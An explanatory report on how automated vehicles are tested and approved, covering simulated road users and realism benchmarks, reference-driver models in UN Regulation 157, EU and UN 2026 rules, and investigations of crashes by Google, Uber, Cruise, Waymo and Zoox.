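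Vehicles can also fail in scenarios that are on the list. Waymo recalled about 3,800 vehicles in May 2026 because some failed to avoid flooded roads, and 3,871 in June because some could drive into closed roadworks at high speed. *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (具身研习社, 2026), a Chinese trade column, points out that neither situation is unusual, and that familiar conditions can combine with speed, traffic and temporary signs to cause new failures. A manufacturer that has tested "roadworks" may have tested only a few of these combinations.

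### One cut-in with three simulated drivers

Suppose the concrete cut-in above happened to a human driver travelling at 20 m/s, with another car 20 metres behind at the same speed. The human slowed at 2 m/s² to match the slower car's 12 m/s, and the driver behind did the same a second later. Engineers then put the test vehicle in the human's place. It brakes at 5 m/s² and slows to 10 m/s to open a gap. Whether the car behind hits it depends on how the engineers simulate that car.

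Testers can replay the recording with the test vehicle in place of the human driver. The car behind then slows exactly as it did in the recording. Because the test vehicle brakes harder than the human did, the car behind hits it after 3.8 seconds, at about 16 km/h.

They can use a rule, such as the Intelligent Driver Model. This gives a following car's acceleration as:

a × [1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (s* / s)²], where s* = s₀ + vT + v × Δv / 2√(ab)

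| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v, v₀ | Current speed; speed the driver would like | v₀ = 30 m/s |
| s, s₀ | Current gap; smallest acceptable gap | s₀ = 2 m |
| Δv | How fast the gap is closing | Starts at zero |
| T | Time gap the driver prefers | 0.8 s |
| a, b | Maximum acceleration; comfortable braking | 2 m/s² each |

With these values, the simulated driver stays 20 metres behind the test vehicle. When the test vehicle brakes, the simulated driver immediately brakes at up to about 4.5 m/s² and settles about 10 metres behind.

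The third option is a learned agent, a neural network trained on recorded traffic. It can behave differently each time, so engineers run the scene repeatedly. When the agent drives the car behind and brakes as hard as the test vehicle, each second of delay shortens the gap by 10 metres, and a delay of more than two seconds causes a crash. If the agent brakes within a second and a half in 30 of 32 runs and takes longer than two seconds in the other two, those two runs end in a crash.

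| Simulated driver behind | Result | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed recording | Collision | The vehicle is unsafe |
| Intelligent Driver Model | No collision | The vehicle is safe |
| Learned agent | 2 collisions in 32 runs | The vehicle causes a crash about 6% of the time |

The replayed collision is mostly an artefact, since a real driver would probably have braked harder. But if engineers dismissed every rear-end collision for this reason, they would miss vehicles that brake more sharply than people expect. Replay can also make a vehicle look better than it is. Yadav and Meisen point out that a vehicle can learn to wait for a gap that the recording guarantees, without having to negotiate for one.

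The rule-based driver reacts faster than a human would because the standard formula has no reaction time. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) criticises such rules more generally for not capturing how varied human drivers are.

The learned agent gives the most useful result, a crash rate, although two crashes in 32 runs are consistent with any true rate from about 1% to 21%. The measured rate also depends on whether the training recordings included enough inattentive drivers. Yadav and Meisen chose replay for their final tests because, with learned agents, they couldn't have separated the vehicle's errors from the simulator's. That choice is reasonable for comparing research methods, but a manufacturer should run all three kinds of test and, where the results differ, examine what the other driver did.

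### Waymo's simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler

The best-known test based on crash records is now mainly of historical interest. In 2021, John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo published simulations of 72 fatal crashes that happened between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo was by then running its taxi service. They reconstructed each crash and replaced one vehicle with a simulated Waymo vehicle. It replaced either the initiator, whose action started the conflict, or the responder, which had to react. They simulated some crashes with the Waymo vehicle in each role, which gave 91 simulations.

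| Role of the Waymo vehicle | Simulations | Avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In all three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the Waymo vehicle from behind.

The perfect result for initiators is weaker evidence of driving skill than the 82% for responders. Many fatal crashes start with someone speeding, running a red light or driving drunk, and a vehicle that does none of these things avoids the crash without any special skill. With 39 responder cases, though, the true rate could be anywhere from about 66% to 92%. Like any replay, a reconstruction also leaves out how other people would have reacted to the Waymo vehicle. And reconstructing human drivers' crashes can't reveal new kinds of crash that an automated vehicle might cause, such as driving into floodwater that most people would avoid.

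### Scoring the realism of simulated road users

Waymo's *Sim Agents* describes the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, the main public comparison of simulated road users. Entrants receive about one second of recorded traffic and must simulate the next eight seconds for every road user in the scene, 32 times. They must keep the model of the automated vehicle separate from the model of the other road users, so that the simulated traffic could in principle be used with new driving software.

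Each scene has only one recorded future, so Waymo checks how probable the simulations make it. For speed, for instance, the scoring software sorts the 32 simulated values at each moment into bands. If eight of them fall in the same band as the recorded speed, the recorded speed has a likelihood of about 0.25. Even a perfect simulator would score below 1, because real drivers vary and no one speed was certain. The overall score is a weighted average of such likelihoods. Pei and colleagues give the 2025 weights:

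| What the score compares | Weight |
|---|---|
| Whether road users collide | 25% |
| Whether they leave the road | 25% |
| Distance and time to a collision with others | 20% |
| Speed, acceleration and turning | 20% |
| Distance to the road edge; running red lights | 10% |

The scores below all use the 2025 weights.

| Simulated road users | Realism score |
|---|---|
| Constant speed and direction | 0.3985 |
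| CNeVA (2026) | 0.7145 |
| SMART (2024, retested) | 0.7814 |
| SMART-R1 (2025) | 0.7858 |
| AutoWorld (2026) | 0.7865 |

CNeVA, from *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), lets engineers adjust how its agents behave, at some loss of realism. That may be worthwhile for a tester who needs an aggressive driver. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports that SUMO, a long-established simulator with hand-written rules, scored 0.653 on the slightly different 2024 metrics.

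The top scores differ very little, and some teams now train directly on the score. A gain obtained this way is weaker evidence that the agents have become more like people. Pei and colleagues used the score as the reward for SMART-R1. In their smaller validation test, this training raised realism from 0.7734 with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.7746, but it increased the error of the closest simulated path from 1.40 to 1.42 metres. *RLFTSim* (2026) also fine-tunes on the score.

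Ordinary recordings contain almost no crashes, which is the larger problem for validation. An agent that never collides does very well on the most heavily weighted items, but it can't show what happens when someone brakes late. A high score doesn't guarantee careful driving. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the agents with the highest realism score, 0.755, collided more often than less realistic ones. The challenge also scores only selected road users, so *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) adds a check on collisions and broken traffic rules among all moving road users.

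### What generative world models add

A world model is a network that learns to predict how a whole scene will change, often as camera images or lidar readings. Most traffic simulators instead learn from simplified data in which each car is a moving box. *AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) gives the example of a driver who slows near a blind junction. The boxes record the slowing but not the building that blocked the view, so the simulator can't learn why the driver slowed.

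AutoWorld predicts from lidar which parts of the space around the vehicle will be occupied, then uses that prediction to generate each road user's movements. On nuPlan recordings, its simulated traffic had a collision rate of 8%, compared with 24% or more for six earlier methods. Its lead was much smaller on Waymo's challenge, where it scored 0.0007 more than SMART-R1.

Other world models produce video, which lets engineers test the vehicle's cameras and planner together. Theocharous and colleagues warn that such models can add things that were never there, and that controlling exactly when and where two vehicles meet is still hard. In the cut-in example, moving the other car by two metres can determine whether a crash is avoidable. Generated video is therefore more useful for finding possible problems than for measuring how often they occur.

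### When the simulator and the predictor learn from the same data

The Sim Agents Challenge uses the same recordings as Waymo's prediction benchmark, and Pei and colleagues note that early learned simulators mostly borrowed the designs of prediction networks. When a predictor and a simulator are trained on the same recordings, any kind of behaviour missing from the recordings will be missing from both the predictions and the simulations. A manufacturer that trains both on its own fleet's data has this problem too.

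Suppose 3% of drivers refuse to let a merging vehicle in, but only 0.5% do so in the training data, perhaps because the human drivers who made the recordings merged only when someone had left them room. A predictor trained on this data predicts five refusals in 1,000 merges, and a simulator built from the same data produces about five. The predictor looks well calibrated and the vehicle seems safe, but on the road the vehicle will meet about 30 refusals in 1,000 merges. More simulation won't reveal the error, because the simulator has the same error.

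Holding back some recordings to test the simulator helps guard against memorisation, but not if the same fleet collected all the recordings in the same way. Data from another city or from roadside cameras would be more independent.

Another option is self-play, in which simulated drivers learn by driving among copies of themselves, with rewards for goals such as making progress without crashing. *TerraZero* (2026) trains its agents this way, using maps but no recorded driving. Such agents don't inherit the gaps in the recordings, but they are less like people. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, agents trained purely by self-play scored 0.68 for realism, with unusual speeds and accelerations, and adding a little human data raised the score to 0.725. Self-play agents are still useful as a second check, unless the manufacturer also trained its planner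 by self-play, because the agents and the planner may then share habits that no human driver has.

### Checking a simulator against the track and the road

The Commission's regulation accepts simulation as evidence only if the manufacturer shows that the simulator is credible. The manufacturer chooses a set of scenarios, runs them in the simulator and physically, and compares quantities such as detection rates, positions over time and the moment braking starts. It must also find out which inputs affect the results most, estimate how uncertain the results are, and add a safety margin where necessary. If the simulator uses random behaviour, any run must be exactly repeatable. The authority reviews the documents and may carry out its own physical tests.

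Suppose the simulator predicts that a vehicle will stop from 50 km/h in 12.0 metres, but in ten track tests the vehicle needs 12.8 metres on average and 13.6 at worst. The simulator underestimates the stopping distance, so the manufacturer should correct it or treat any simulated stop with less than 1.6 metres to spare as a failure. The regulation doesn't specify how closely the simulation must match the tests, so the manufacturer sets the threshold and has to justify it.

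Track tests work well for brakes and sensors but are of little use for studying other drivers, because the road users on a track are dummies or staff following instructions. The regulation lists interaction between road users among the models that a manufacturer may validate separately, but gives no method for doing so. The obvious method is to compare simulated drivers with those the fleet has met in similar situations. If simulated drivers start braking after 1.0 seconds on average and real ones after 1.4, a real follower in the cut-in example ends up 6 metres behind the test vehicle, compared with 10 in the simulation.

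The drivers who are slowest to brake matter more than the average driver. If 1% take longer than two seconds, engineers need about 10,000 recorded encounters to estimate that share to within about a tenth of its value. Those encounters should involve the automated vehicle itself, since people may follow it differently than they follow a car with a human driver.

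## Judging the vehicle against a human driver and approving it

After testing, an authority has to decide whether the results are good enough. Since no vehicle can avoid every collision, regulators have to decide which collisions an ADS must avoid, even when someone else created the danger, and which they will excuse. Most of them compare the vehicle with a competent and careful human driver, but they disagree about how much of that driver's performance to specify in numbers.

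### The cut-in rule in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, which took effect in 2021, covers automated lane keeping on motorways. With these systems, the driver can stop watching the road but must take over on request. The regulation contains an early numerical limit for cut-ins.

The limit is a time to collision, which is how long two road users would take to collide if neither changed speed. When one vehicle is behind another, this is the gap divided by the closing speed. The automated vehicle must avoid the collision if the time to collision is more than:

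v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

Here v is the closing speed in metres per second. A vehicle braking at 6 m/s² needs v²/12 metres to lose that speed, and dividing that distance by v gives the first term. The 0.35 seconds allow for the system's reaction and for the brakes to reach full force. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the limit is about 1.2 seconds, or 11.8 metres.

The gap is measured from the moment the other car's front wheel is 30 centimetres over the lane marking. The rule applies only if that car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand and the car then keeps its speed.

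An annex to the regulation describes a model of a competent and careful driver, which assessors can use to judge whether a collision was preventable:

| Step | Value for a cut-in |
|---|---|
| The driver starts to assess the risk | When the other car's centre is 0.375 m from the middle of its lane |
| Assessing the risk takes | 0.4 s |
| Moving to the brake takes | 0.75 s |
| Reaching full braking takes | 0.6 s |
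| Full braking is | 7.6 m/s² (0.774 g) |

At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before this driver brakes and by another 9.5 metres during braking, a total of 21 metres. That looks far worse than the 11.8 metres required of the vehicle, but the model driver starts reacting earlier. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a car 1.9 metres wide moves 1.1 metres sideways before it reaches the point where the regulation measures the gap. The model driver has been reacting since the first 0.375 metres. How much time this gives the driver depends on how quickly the car moves across:

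| Sideways speed | Driver's head start | Gap the model driver needs | Gap in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 1.45 s | 6.5 m | 11.8 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.73 s | 13.7 m | 11.8 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.48 s | 16.1 m | 11.8 m |

The formula therefore requires more than the model driver can manage in a quick cut-in, but less than it can manage in a slow one. A system that ignored a slowly drifting car until it crossed the line could satisfy the formula and still hit a car that an attentive person would have avoided. An assessor who also used the model driver would notice this weakness. The rule no longer applies when the car moves sideways faster than about 1.5 m/s, because the movement is then visible for less than 0.72 seconds.

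The model driver also does nothing until the other car starts to move across. Many people would slow down earlier, for example when they see that car come up behind a slow lorry. A later version of the regulation added a second model, which starts braking gently before the gap becomes critical.

### Waymo's driver who never looks away

In 2022, Waymo published a model of a reference driver called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"). This imaginary driver is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone, but still has human reaction times.

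A driver's response time depends on how quickly evidence builds up that another road user is not doing what the driver expected. The driver responds quickly if a car swerves suddenly, but takes longer if it drifts over gradually. Waymo's researchers fitted this relationship to recordings of real collisions and near-collisions. The resulting model is more realistic than one that gives the driver the same delay in every situation, although someone has to judge when the other road user's behaviour first became surprising.

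Waymo then put both NIEON and its own system into the reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, in the responder's role.

| | NIEON | Waymo's system |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes avoided | 62.5% | 75% |
| Reduction in the risk of serious injury | 84% | 93% |

The percentages fit 10 and 12 crashes out of 16, so the difference may be only two crashes, which is too few to show that Waymo's system is better at avoiding crashes than an attentive person. The NIEON result still suggests that a driver who kept watching would have avoided most of these crashes.

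NIEON is a demanding standard because it assumes a driver who never looks away, as real drivers sometimes do. But it tests only the response to a conflict that has already begun, so a vehicle with fast reactions can outperform it and still be worse than people at avoiding conflicts. A company that designs both the vehicle and the reference driver also makes many modelling choices, each of which can change the result. An authority should therefore vary the model's reaction times and check whether the vehicle still outperforms it.

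The British government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) notes that one operator compares its system with an "ideal human driver". The consultation accepts that such a driver may resemble a careful and competent one "under some definitions". It proposes that any human data used for such comparisons should represent drivers in Great Britain who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. The values in Regulation 157's driver model come largely from Japanese data, so a manufacturer might have to show that they suit British roads.

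### What the European Union requires

The European Commission's regulation covers vehicles that drive themselves within a set area or between fixed hubs, and cars that park themselves. Its cut-in formula, given earlier, is almost the same as Regulation 157's, but allows 0.25 seconds instead of 0.35. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the vehicle must avoid a collision if the gap is more than 10.8 metres.

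For a shuttle with standing or unbelted passengers, the formula assumes braking of 2.4 m/s² in a cut-in, which corresponds to a gap of 22.4 metres. The regulation therefore does not require a shuttle to avoid many collisions that a car would have to avoid, presumably because hard braking could throw its passengers to the floor. If a pedestrian or cyclist is in danger, the assumed braking returns to 6 m/s².

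The limits apply in all weather. On a road where the tyres can deliver only 4 m/s², no vehicle could meet the 6 m/s² limit by braking alone. The manufacturer would have to exclude such roads from the operational design domain (ODD) or justify a different limit.

The regulation also sets limits for other dangers:

| Danger | What the vehicle must do |
|---|---|
| The vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can | Avoid the collision, unless another vehicle has cut in |
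| A pedestrian in plain view crosses at up to 5 km/h | Avoid the collision at speeds up to 60 km/h |
| A cyclist in plain view crosses at up to 15 km/h | Avoid the collision at speeds up to 60 km/h |
| A pedestrian or cyclist crosses from behind an obstruction | Hit them at least 20 km/h slower |

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety lets the manufacturer choose how hard the vehicle ahead is assumed to brake, but under the rule in the first row, the automated vehicle can no longer assume gentle braking. The exception for cut-ins is harder to avoid. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) quotes a draft which accepted that a vehicle sometimes loses its safe gap because of other road users and must then restore it. But the cut-in formula assumes that the other car keeps its speed, and the rule on braking excludes cut-ins, so neither clearly covers a driver who cuts in and then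 brakes hard.

The walking and cycling speeds are also low. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, called the speeds in the draft unrealistic in its *Response to the draft implementing act on certain automated driving systems (ADS)*. Groups representing cyclists and pedestrians signed its letter to the Commission. The objection seems right for the adopted limits too. Jaywalkers in the study cited earlier averaged 1.8 m/s, or 6.5 km/h, and a running child is much faster. When someone crosses faster than the limit, the vehicle may switch from avoiding the collision to reducing its severity only if the manufacturer can show that this is safer.

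Other rules protect drivers who have priority. When the vehicle turns into a road, traffic there should not have to slow down. If it does, the regulation assumes that those drivers take 1.5 seconds to react and then brake at no more than 3 m/s². By that standard, the merge described earlier, 10 metres ahead of a car travelling 5 m/s faster, would be too close because the driver behind would need 11.7 metres.

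Manufacturers may depart from these values if they document their own and show that the vehicle is still free of unreasonable risk. They also have to set an overall safety target, for which the Commission suggests one death per ten million hours of operation. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each running ten hours a day, would have to operate for about five and a half years without a death to show with 95% confidence that it meets this target. The authority therefore has to approve the vehicle on other evidence, although the target can guide the design.

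That evidence consists of the manufacturer's documents, an audit of how it manages safety, and tests of the vehicle in the most relevant scenarios. The authority spot-checks that the vehicle and the manufacturer's processes match the documents. After approval, the manufacturer remains responsible for the vehicle's safety throughout the vehicle's life.

The EU has limited each type of driverless vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares for the lifting of that limit, starting with automated valet parking. Parking systems may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with anyone or anything in their path. The approval authority sets the pass marks.

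No vehicle can follow this rule literally, since a person may step out half a metre in front of it. In practice, the rule forces vehicles to drive slowly. Under the Commission's braking assumptions, a vehicle needs about 7.9 metres to stop from 30 km/h but only 1.3 metres from 10 km/h. A strict rule is practical in a car park, where driving slowly causes little delay, but on a main road it would severely disrupt traffic.

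### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations voted for two sets of rules on automated driving, Global Technical Regulation 26 and UN Regulation 185. They have similar content but belong to different treaties. Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation also suits countries that don't, such as the United States.

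As of December 2026, Regulation 185 is not yet in force, and late January 2027 is the earliest likely date. The legal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, describes it as a draft and gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will be adopted and enter into force on the day that period ends. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the regulation should enter into force in about a month, which was wrong for Regulation 185.

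The vote established the Global Technical Regulation, but manufacturers don't have to follow it until a country writes it into national law. A country that decides not to do so has to explain why in writing, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency.

Both sets of rules require three kinds of evidence from the manufacturer. It must run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling hazards from design to the end of service. It must also test the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and present a safety case that draws the evidence together. The authority reviews all this and can ask for further tests.

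The rules mostly lack pass marks. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, quotes the draft's main requirements. The driving must not cause a collision, and the system must try to reduce the severity of any collision it can't avoid. They include no distances or times like those in Regulation 157.

When someone else causes the danger, the vehicle is again judged against a human driver. *Automated vehicles* quotes Regulation 185 as requiring safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". The manufacturer has to turn this requirement into something engineers can test. A British proposal for the official guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let the manufacturer use either a reference driver or a list of good driving behaviours, as long as it explains its choice and allows for national differences.

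The choice of reference driver can decide whether a vehicle passes. Suppose a car cuts in 12.5 metres ahead, moving sideways at 1 m/s, and the closing speed is 10 m/s. Under Regulation 157's formula, an ADS must avoid the collision. The model driver in the same regulation needs 13.7 metres to avoid it, and would hit the car at a closing speed of about 15 km/h. A manufacturer that adopted this driver as its reference under Regulation 185 could classify the collision as unpreventable. An authority could reject that classification but would have to argue against it, whereas under Regulation 157 it could simply apply the formula.

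A vehicle can also be judged against a list of behaviours instead of a mathematical model of a driver. The British draft has ten principles, including responding to hazards early, behaving predictably and taking particular care around vulnerable people. The Dutch approval authority is considering a more concrete standard for lane-keeping systems, based on a driver skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. An examiner can recognise poor anticipation that a braking formula would not detect. But examiners may disagree with each other, and they cannot watch the millions of simulated encounters on which much of the safety case depends.

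UN experts also had to decide which behaviours of other road users the vehicle should be ready for, and an annex lists them. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reports that the annex describes animals' behaviour in as much detail as pedestrians' and cyclists'. When an advocacy group proposed adding animals to the definition of other road users, some experts asked whether vehicles would then have to respond to insects.

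The EU regulation has a similar list, which includes vehicles that drift into the lane and people who cross the road away from a crossing. Such lists help an authority notice when a manufacturer has left something out. But they give no speeds or frequencies, so a manufacturer can cover "pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk" with a test in which the pedestrian walks slowly and in plain view.

Guidance dated 13 November 2026 explains how to apply both sets of rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which summarises an earlier draft, the guidance adds no new obligations, so it can't set binding pass marks. How to assess a vehicle against a competent and careful driver is still under discussion, and GlobalAutoRegs lists the subject on the agenda for a meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December.

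### How cautious a vehicle may be

A manufacturer could meet almost any rule about collisions by making its vehicle drive very cautiously. Approval rules therefore also limit caution. The EU requires the vehicle to adapt to surrounding traffic, for example by not disrupting its flow, and Regulation 185 prohibits unreasonable disruption.

Some disruption is normal. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes a British proposal to clarify that a vehicle may join a motorway from a slip road, slow for traffic lights or wait to turn across oncoming traffic, even though others have to adjust their speed. Otherwise, a strict reader might conclude that a vehicle breaks the rule whenever the driver behind brakes, even slightly.

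The harder cases are matters of degree. Suppose a vehicle is waiting to turn across a stream of 600 cars an hour that arrive at random. Its average wait depends on the gap it insists on:

| Gap the vehicle requires | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 16 seconds |
| 15 seconds | 52 seconds |
| 20 seconds | 2 minutes 22 seconds |

The time a vehicle waits at a junction grows much faster than the gap in traffic it needs before pulling out. A vehicle that needs a 10-second gap might irritate the drivers behind it, while one that needs 20 seconds would block the junction and tempt people to overtake. The proposal's examples don't show at what point between 10 and 20 seconds the disruption becomes unreasonable. A sensible approach would be to measure how long careful drivers wait at the same junction and ask the manufacturer to justify a much longer wait.

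Because of this rule, a manufacturer whose vehicle can't predict which drivers will yield may have to keep it away from junctions where it would get stuck.

### Self-certification in the United States

In the United States, no federal authority approves a vehicle before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the road-safety agency, NHTSA, can investigate and seek a recall if something goes wrong. Sidley notes that federal law requires those standards to be specific and objective. Standards for brakes can meet that requirement, but a duty to drive like a competent and careful person would be hard to write in that form, and a safety case would be even harder.

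The United States has no federal standard for how well an ADS must drive. A company can therefore put a driverless vehicle on the road without showing a federal agency that it handles cut-ins as well as a human would, although states may impose their own conditions. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States won't adopt the UN text as law, but expects the text to influence regulators and manufacturers.

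That influence may come through voluntary guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, NHTSA opened a consultation in July 2026 on updating its guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases, safety management and the behaviours a system should be able to perform. Comments are due by July 2027. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, would give the agency clearer powers and replace differing state rules with a federal framework.

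Self-certification lets companies improve their vehicles without waiting for an official to approve each change. However, outsiders might not examine a company's assumptions about other drivers until they investigate a crash.

### Safety cases or fixed tests

Supporters of fixed tests want authorities to decide how safe is safe enough. ETSC argued that regulators should set the acceptable level and manufacturers should show that they meet it. A fixed test is the same for every company, outsiders can repeat it, and well-written documents aren't enough to pass it. It also works on software that its makers can't explain, because a track test needs only the result. Some newer systems use a single neural network for the whole task from sensing to steering, and Japan has warned the UN group that such a system's decisions are hard to explain or reproduce.

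But fixed tests cover only what their designers thought of, and a manufacturer can tune its vehicle to them. The Regulation 157 formula, though precise, can miss something as ordinary as a car drifting slowly across. Tests are also biased towards whatever is easy to stage, and braking for a dummy is much easier to measure than slowing down because children are playing near the kerb. ETSC complained that the EU draft required vehicles to anticipate danger without explicitly testing whether they did.

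A safety case can cover the particular streets, speeds and road-user habits that a vehicle will meet, as well as how the vehicle anticipates what other road users will do. It also requires the manufacturer to state its assumptions, which a test certificate doesn't. But the manufacturer chooses the argument, and the authority needs experts who can find the weak step in it, which some authorities will have more of than others.

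This matters more because countries recognise each other's approvals. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that, when Switzerland asked, the British representative said the requirements on an authority's competence apply only to the country granting approval, not to those receiving the approved vehicle. One lenient authority could therefore let a vehicle with a weak safety case into many countries.

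The British government argues against replacing either method with a target such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It says early fleets will be too small to show whether they have met the target, and the results would come only after approval.

Approval should probably combine a short set of fixed tests that every vehicle must pass with a safety case for everything else. The authority should choose the exact test values on the day, so that the manufacturer can't prepare for one gap and one speed. It should also ask for results on slow cut-ins, cars that cut in and then brake, and pedestrians who run. The EU regulation comes closest to this model, though its values for pedestrians are too lenient.

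The UN rules may move in the same direction. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's representative told the forum that China's national regulation builds on the draft with more detailed provisions. The UN group plans at least two rounds of amendments, and GlobalAutoRegs gives January 2029 as the deadline for the final drafts.

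## Investigating crashes in which the vehicle misjudged another road user

An authority approves a vehicle partly on the strength of the manufacturer's assumptions about other drivers, and a crash can show that one of them was wrong. The vehicle records what its sensors detected and what its software predicted, whereas a human driver can only try to remember. An investigator can use these recordings to answer five questions:

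1. What did the vehicle detect, and when?
2. What did it predict the other road user would do, and how confident was it?
3. What did the planner do with that prediction?
4. What did the other road user do?
5. What did the repair change?

Suppose an automated vehicle hits a car that pulled out of a side road. If the predictor gave this a 40% chance and the planner kept the vehicle at the same speed, the planner needs fixing. If the predictor gave it a 0.1% chance, the predictor may be at fault, or it may have been right about a rare event. The repair helps check the company's explanation, which is probably incomplete if it blames a wrong prediction but the company changes only the brakes.

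### Who writes the account

In the United States, the public explanation of a crash usually comes from the company that runs the vehicle. When a manufacturer decides that its product has a safety defect, federal rules known as Part 573 require it to file a recall report with NHTSA describing the defect, the chronology and the repair. NHTSA replies with a letter containing a short summary, which doesn't independently confirm what happened. In its letter to the robotaxi company Zoox, *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2025), NHTSA asks Zoox to check the summary against its own records.

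These recalls update the cars' software rather than send the cars back to a garage. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) explains that the company filed its notice to inform the public of an update it had already begun to install.

The forms give dates and fleet sizes that outsiders could hardly get elsewhere, but few measurements. None of the four forms covering the crashes below gives the probability the software assigned to what happened, and in two the company entered "not reported" as the cause. The second question therefore usually gets only a partial answer.

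The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes, examined only one of these six crashes in depth, Uber's. Even in that case, the investigators relied on Uber's own data for the software's predictions, and NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists Uber's chief of staff and a Volvo director as members of the group that studied the software. The investigators could check Uber's record of the car's movements against Volvo's built-in recorders, but those recorders did not store the software's predictions.

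| Crash | Speeds | Injuries | Vehicles recalled | From crash to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February 2016 | Car 3 km/h, bus 24 km/h | None reported | No recall | Within weeks |
| Uber, March 2018 | Car 63 km/h | Pedestrian killed | No recall | 9 months until road tests resumed |
| Cruise, June 2022 | Other car about 64 km/h, Cruise car stopped | Minor, in both cars | 80 | 33 days |
| Cruise, March 2023 | Not stated | Not stated | 300 | 2 days |
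| Waymo, December 2023 | Low relative speeds | None | 444 | 9 days to first update, 32 for the whole fleet |
| Zoox, April 2025 | Robotaxi above 64 km/h | None | 270 | 9 days |

A quick repair limits how long the fleet drives with the fault but leaves little time to test the new software. What the company does before the repair also matters. Cruise switched off the manoeuvre involved in its 2022 crash, and Zoox stopped driving without a person on board until it knew at what speeds the fault occurred. Waymo's filing mentions no such restriction. The companies filed their recalls between 11 and 84 days after the crash, which was longer than most of the repairs took.

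### Google, 2016: expecting a bus to give way

In *Video shows Google self-driving car hitting bus in Silicon Valley* (2016), the Los Angeles Times recounts the accident report for a Google test car that was about to turn right from the wide right-hand lane of El Camino Real in Mountain View, California. Sandbags around a manhole blocked the car's path, so it had to move left within its lane. It let a few cars pass, then pulled out in front of a bus. According to the German broadcaster DW, the car was travelling at 3 km/h and the bus at 24 km/h when the car's left front hit the bus's side.

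Google said at the time that the car had detected the bus and predicted that it would yield. The test driver also expected the bus to yield and didn't take over. This complicates judging the vehicle against a human driver, because the trained test driver made the same mistake.

A bus driver has good reason not to brake for a vehicle edging into the bus's path. Suppose the driver takes a second to react and then brakes at 2.4 m/s², the figure the EU regulation uses for shuttles with standing passengers. From 24 km/h, the bus needs about 16 metres to stop, while a car braking at 6 m/s² after the same delay needs about 10. Google changed its software to predict that buses and other large vehicles would yield less often, which fits this explanation, but the software still relied on other road users to yield.

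### Uber, 2018: a label that kept changing

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier. NTSB reconstructed what it made of her:

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
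| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software based its predictions on an object's category and previous positions. It normally predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would follow the lane, and that unknown objects would stay where they were. But whenever an object's category changed, the software discarded its previous positions. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, most of them stationary.

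The software did not include "crossing the road" as a possible goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still have projected the woman's path from her speed if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

The planner's braking rules then made the situation worse. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking, because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake violently. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not if it would just reduce the impact speed. The planner also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum of 7 m/s², but the software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact.

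If the car had braked without the pause but still built up braking force slowly, it would have hit her at about 56 km/h instead of 63. With the quicker build-up that Uber allowed later, the impact speed would have been about 37 km/h. A correct prediction would have helped much more. The car was about 48 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact, when the software classified her as a bicycle travelling along the next lane. If it had predicted her path correctly then, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres, even within its own braking limits.

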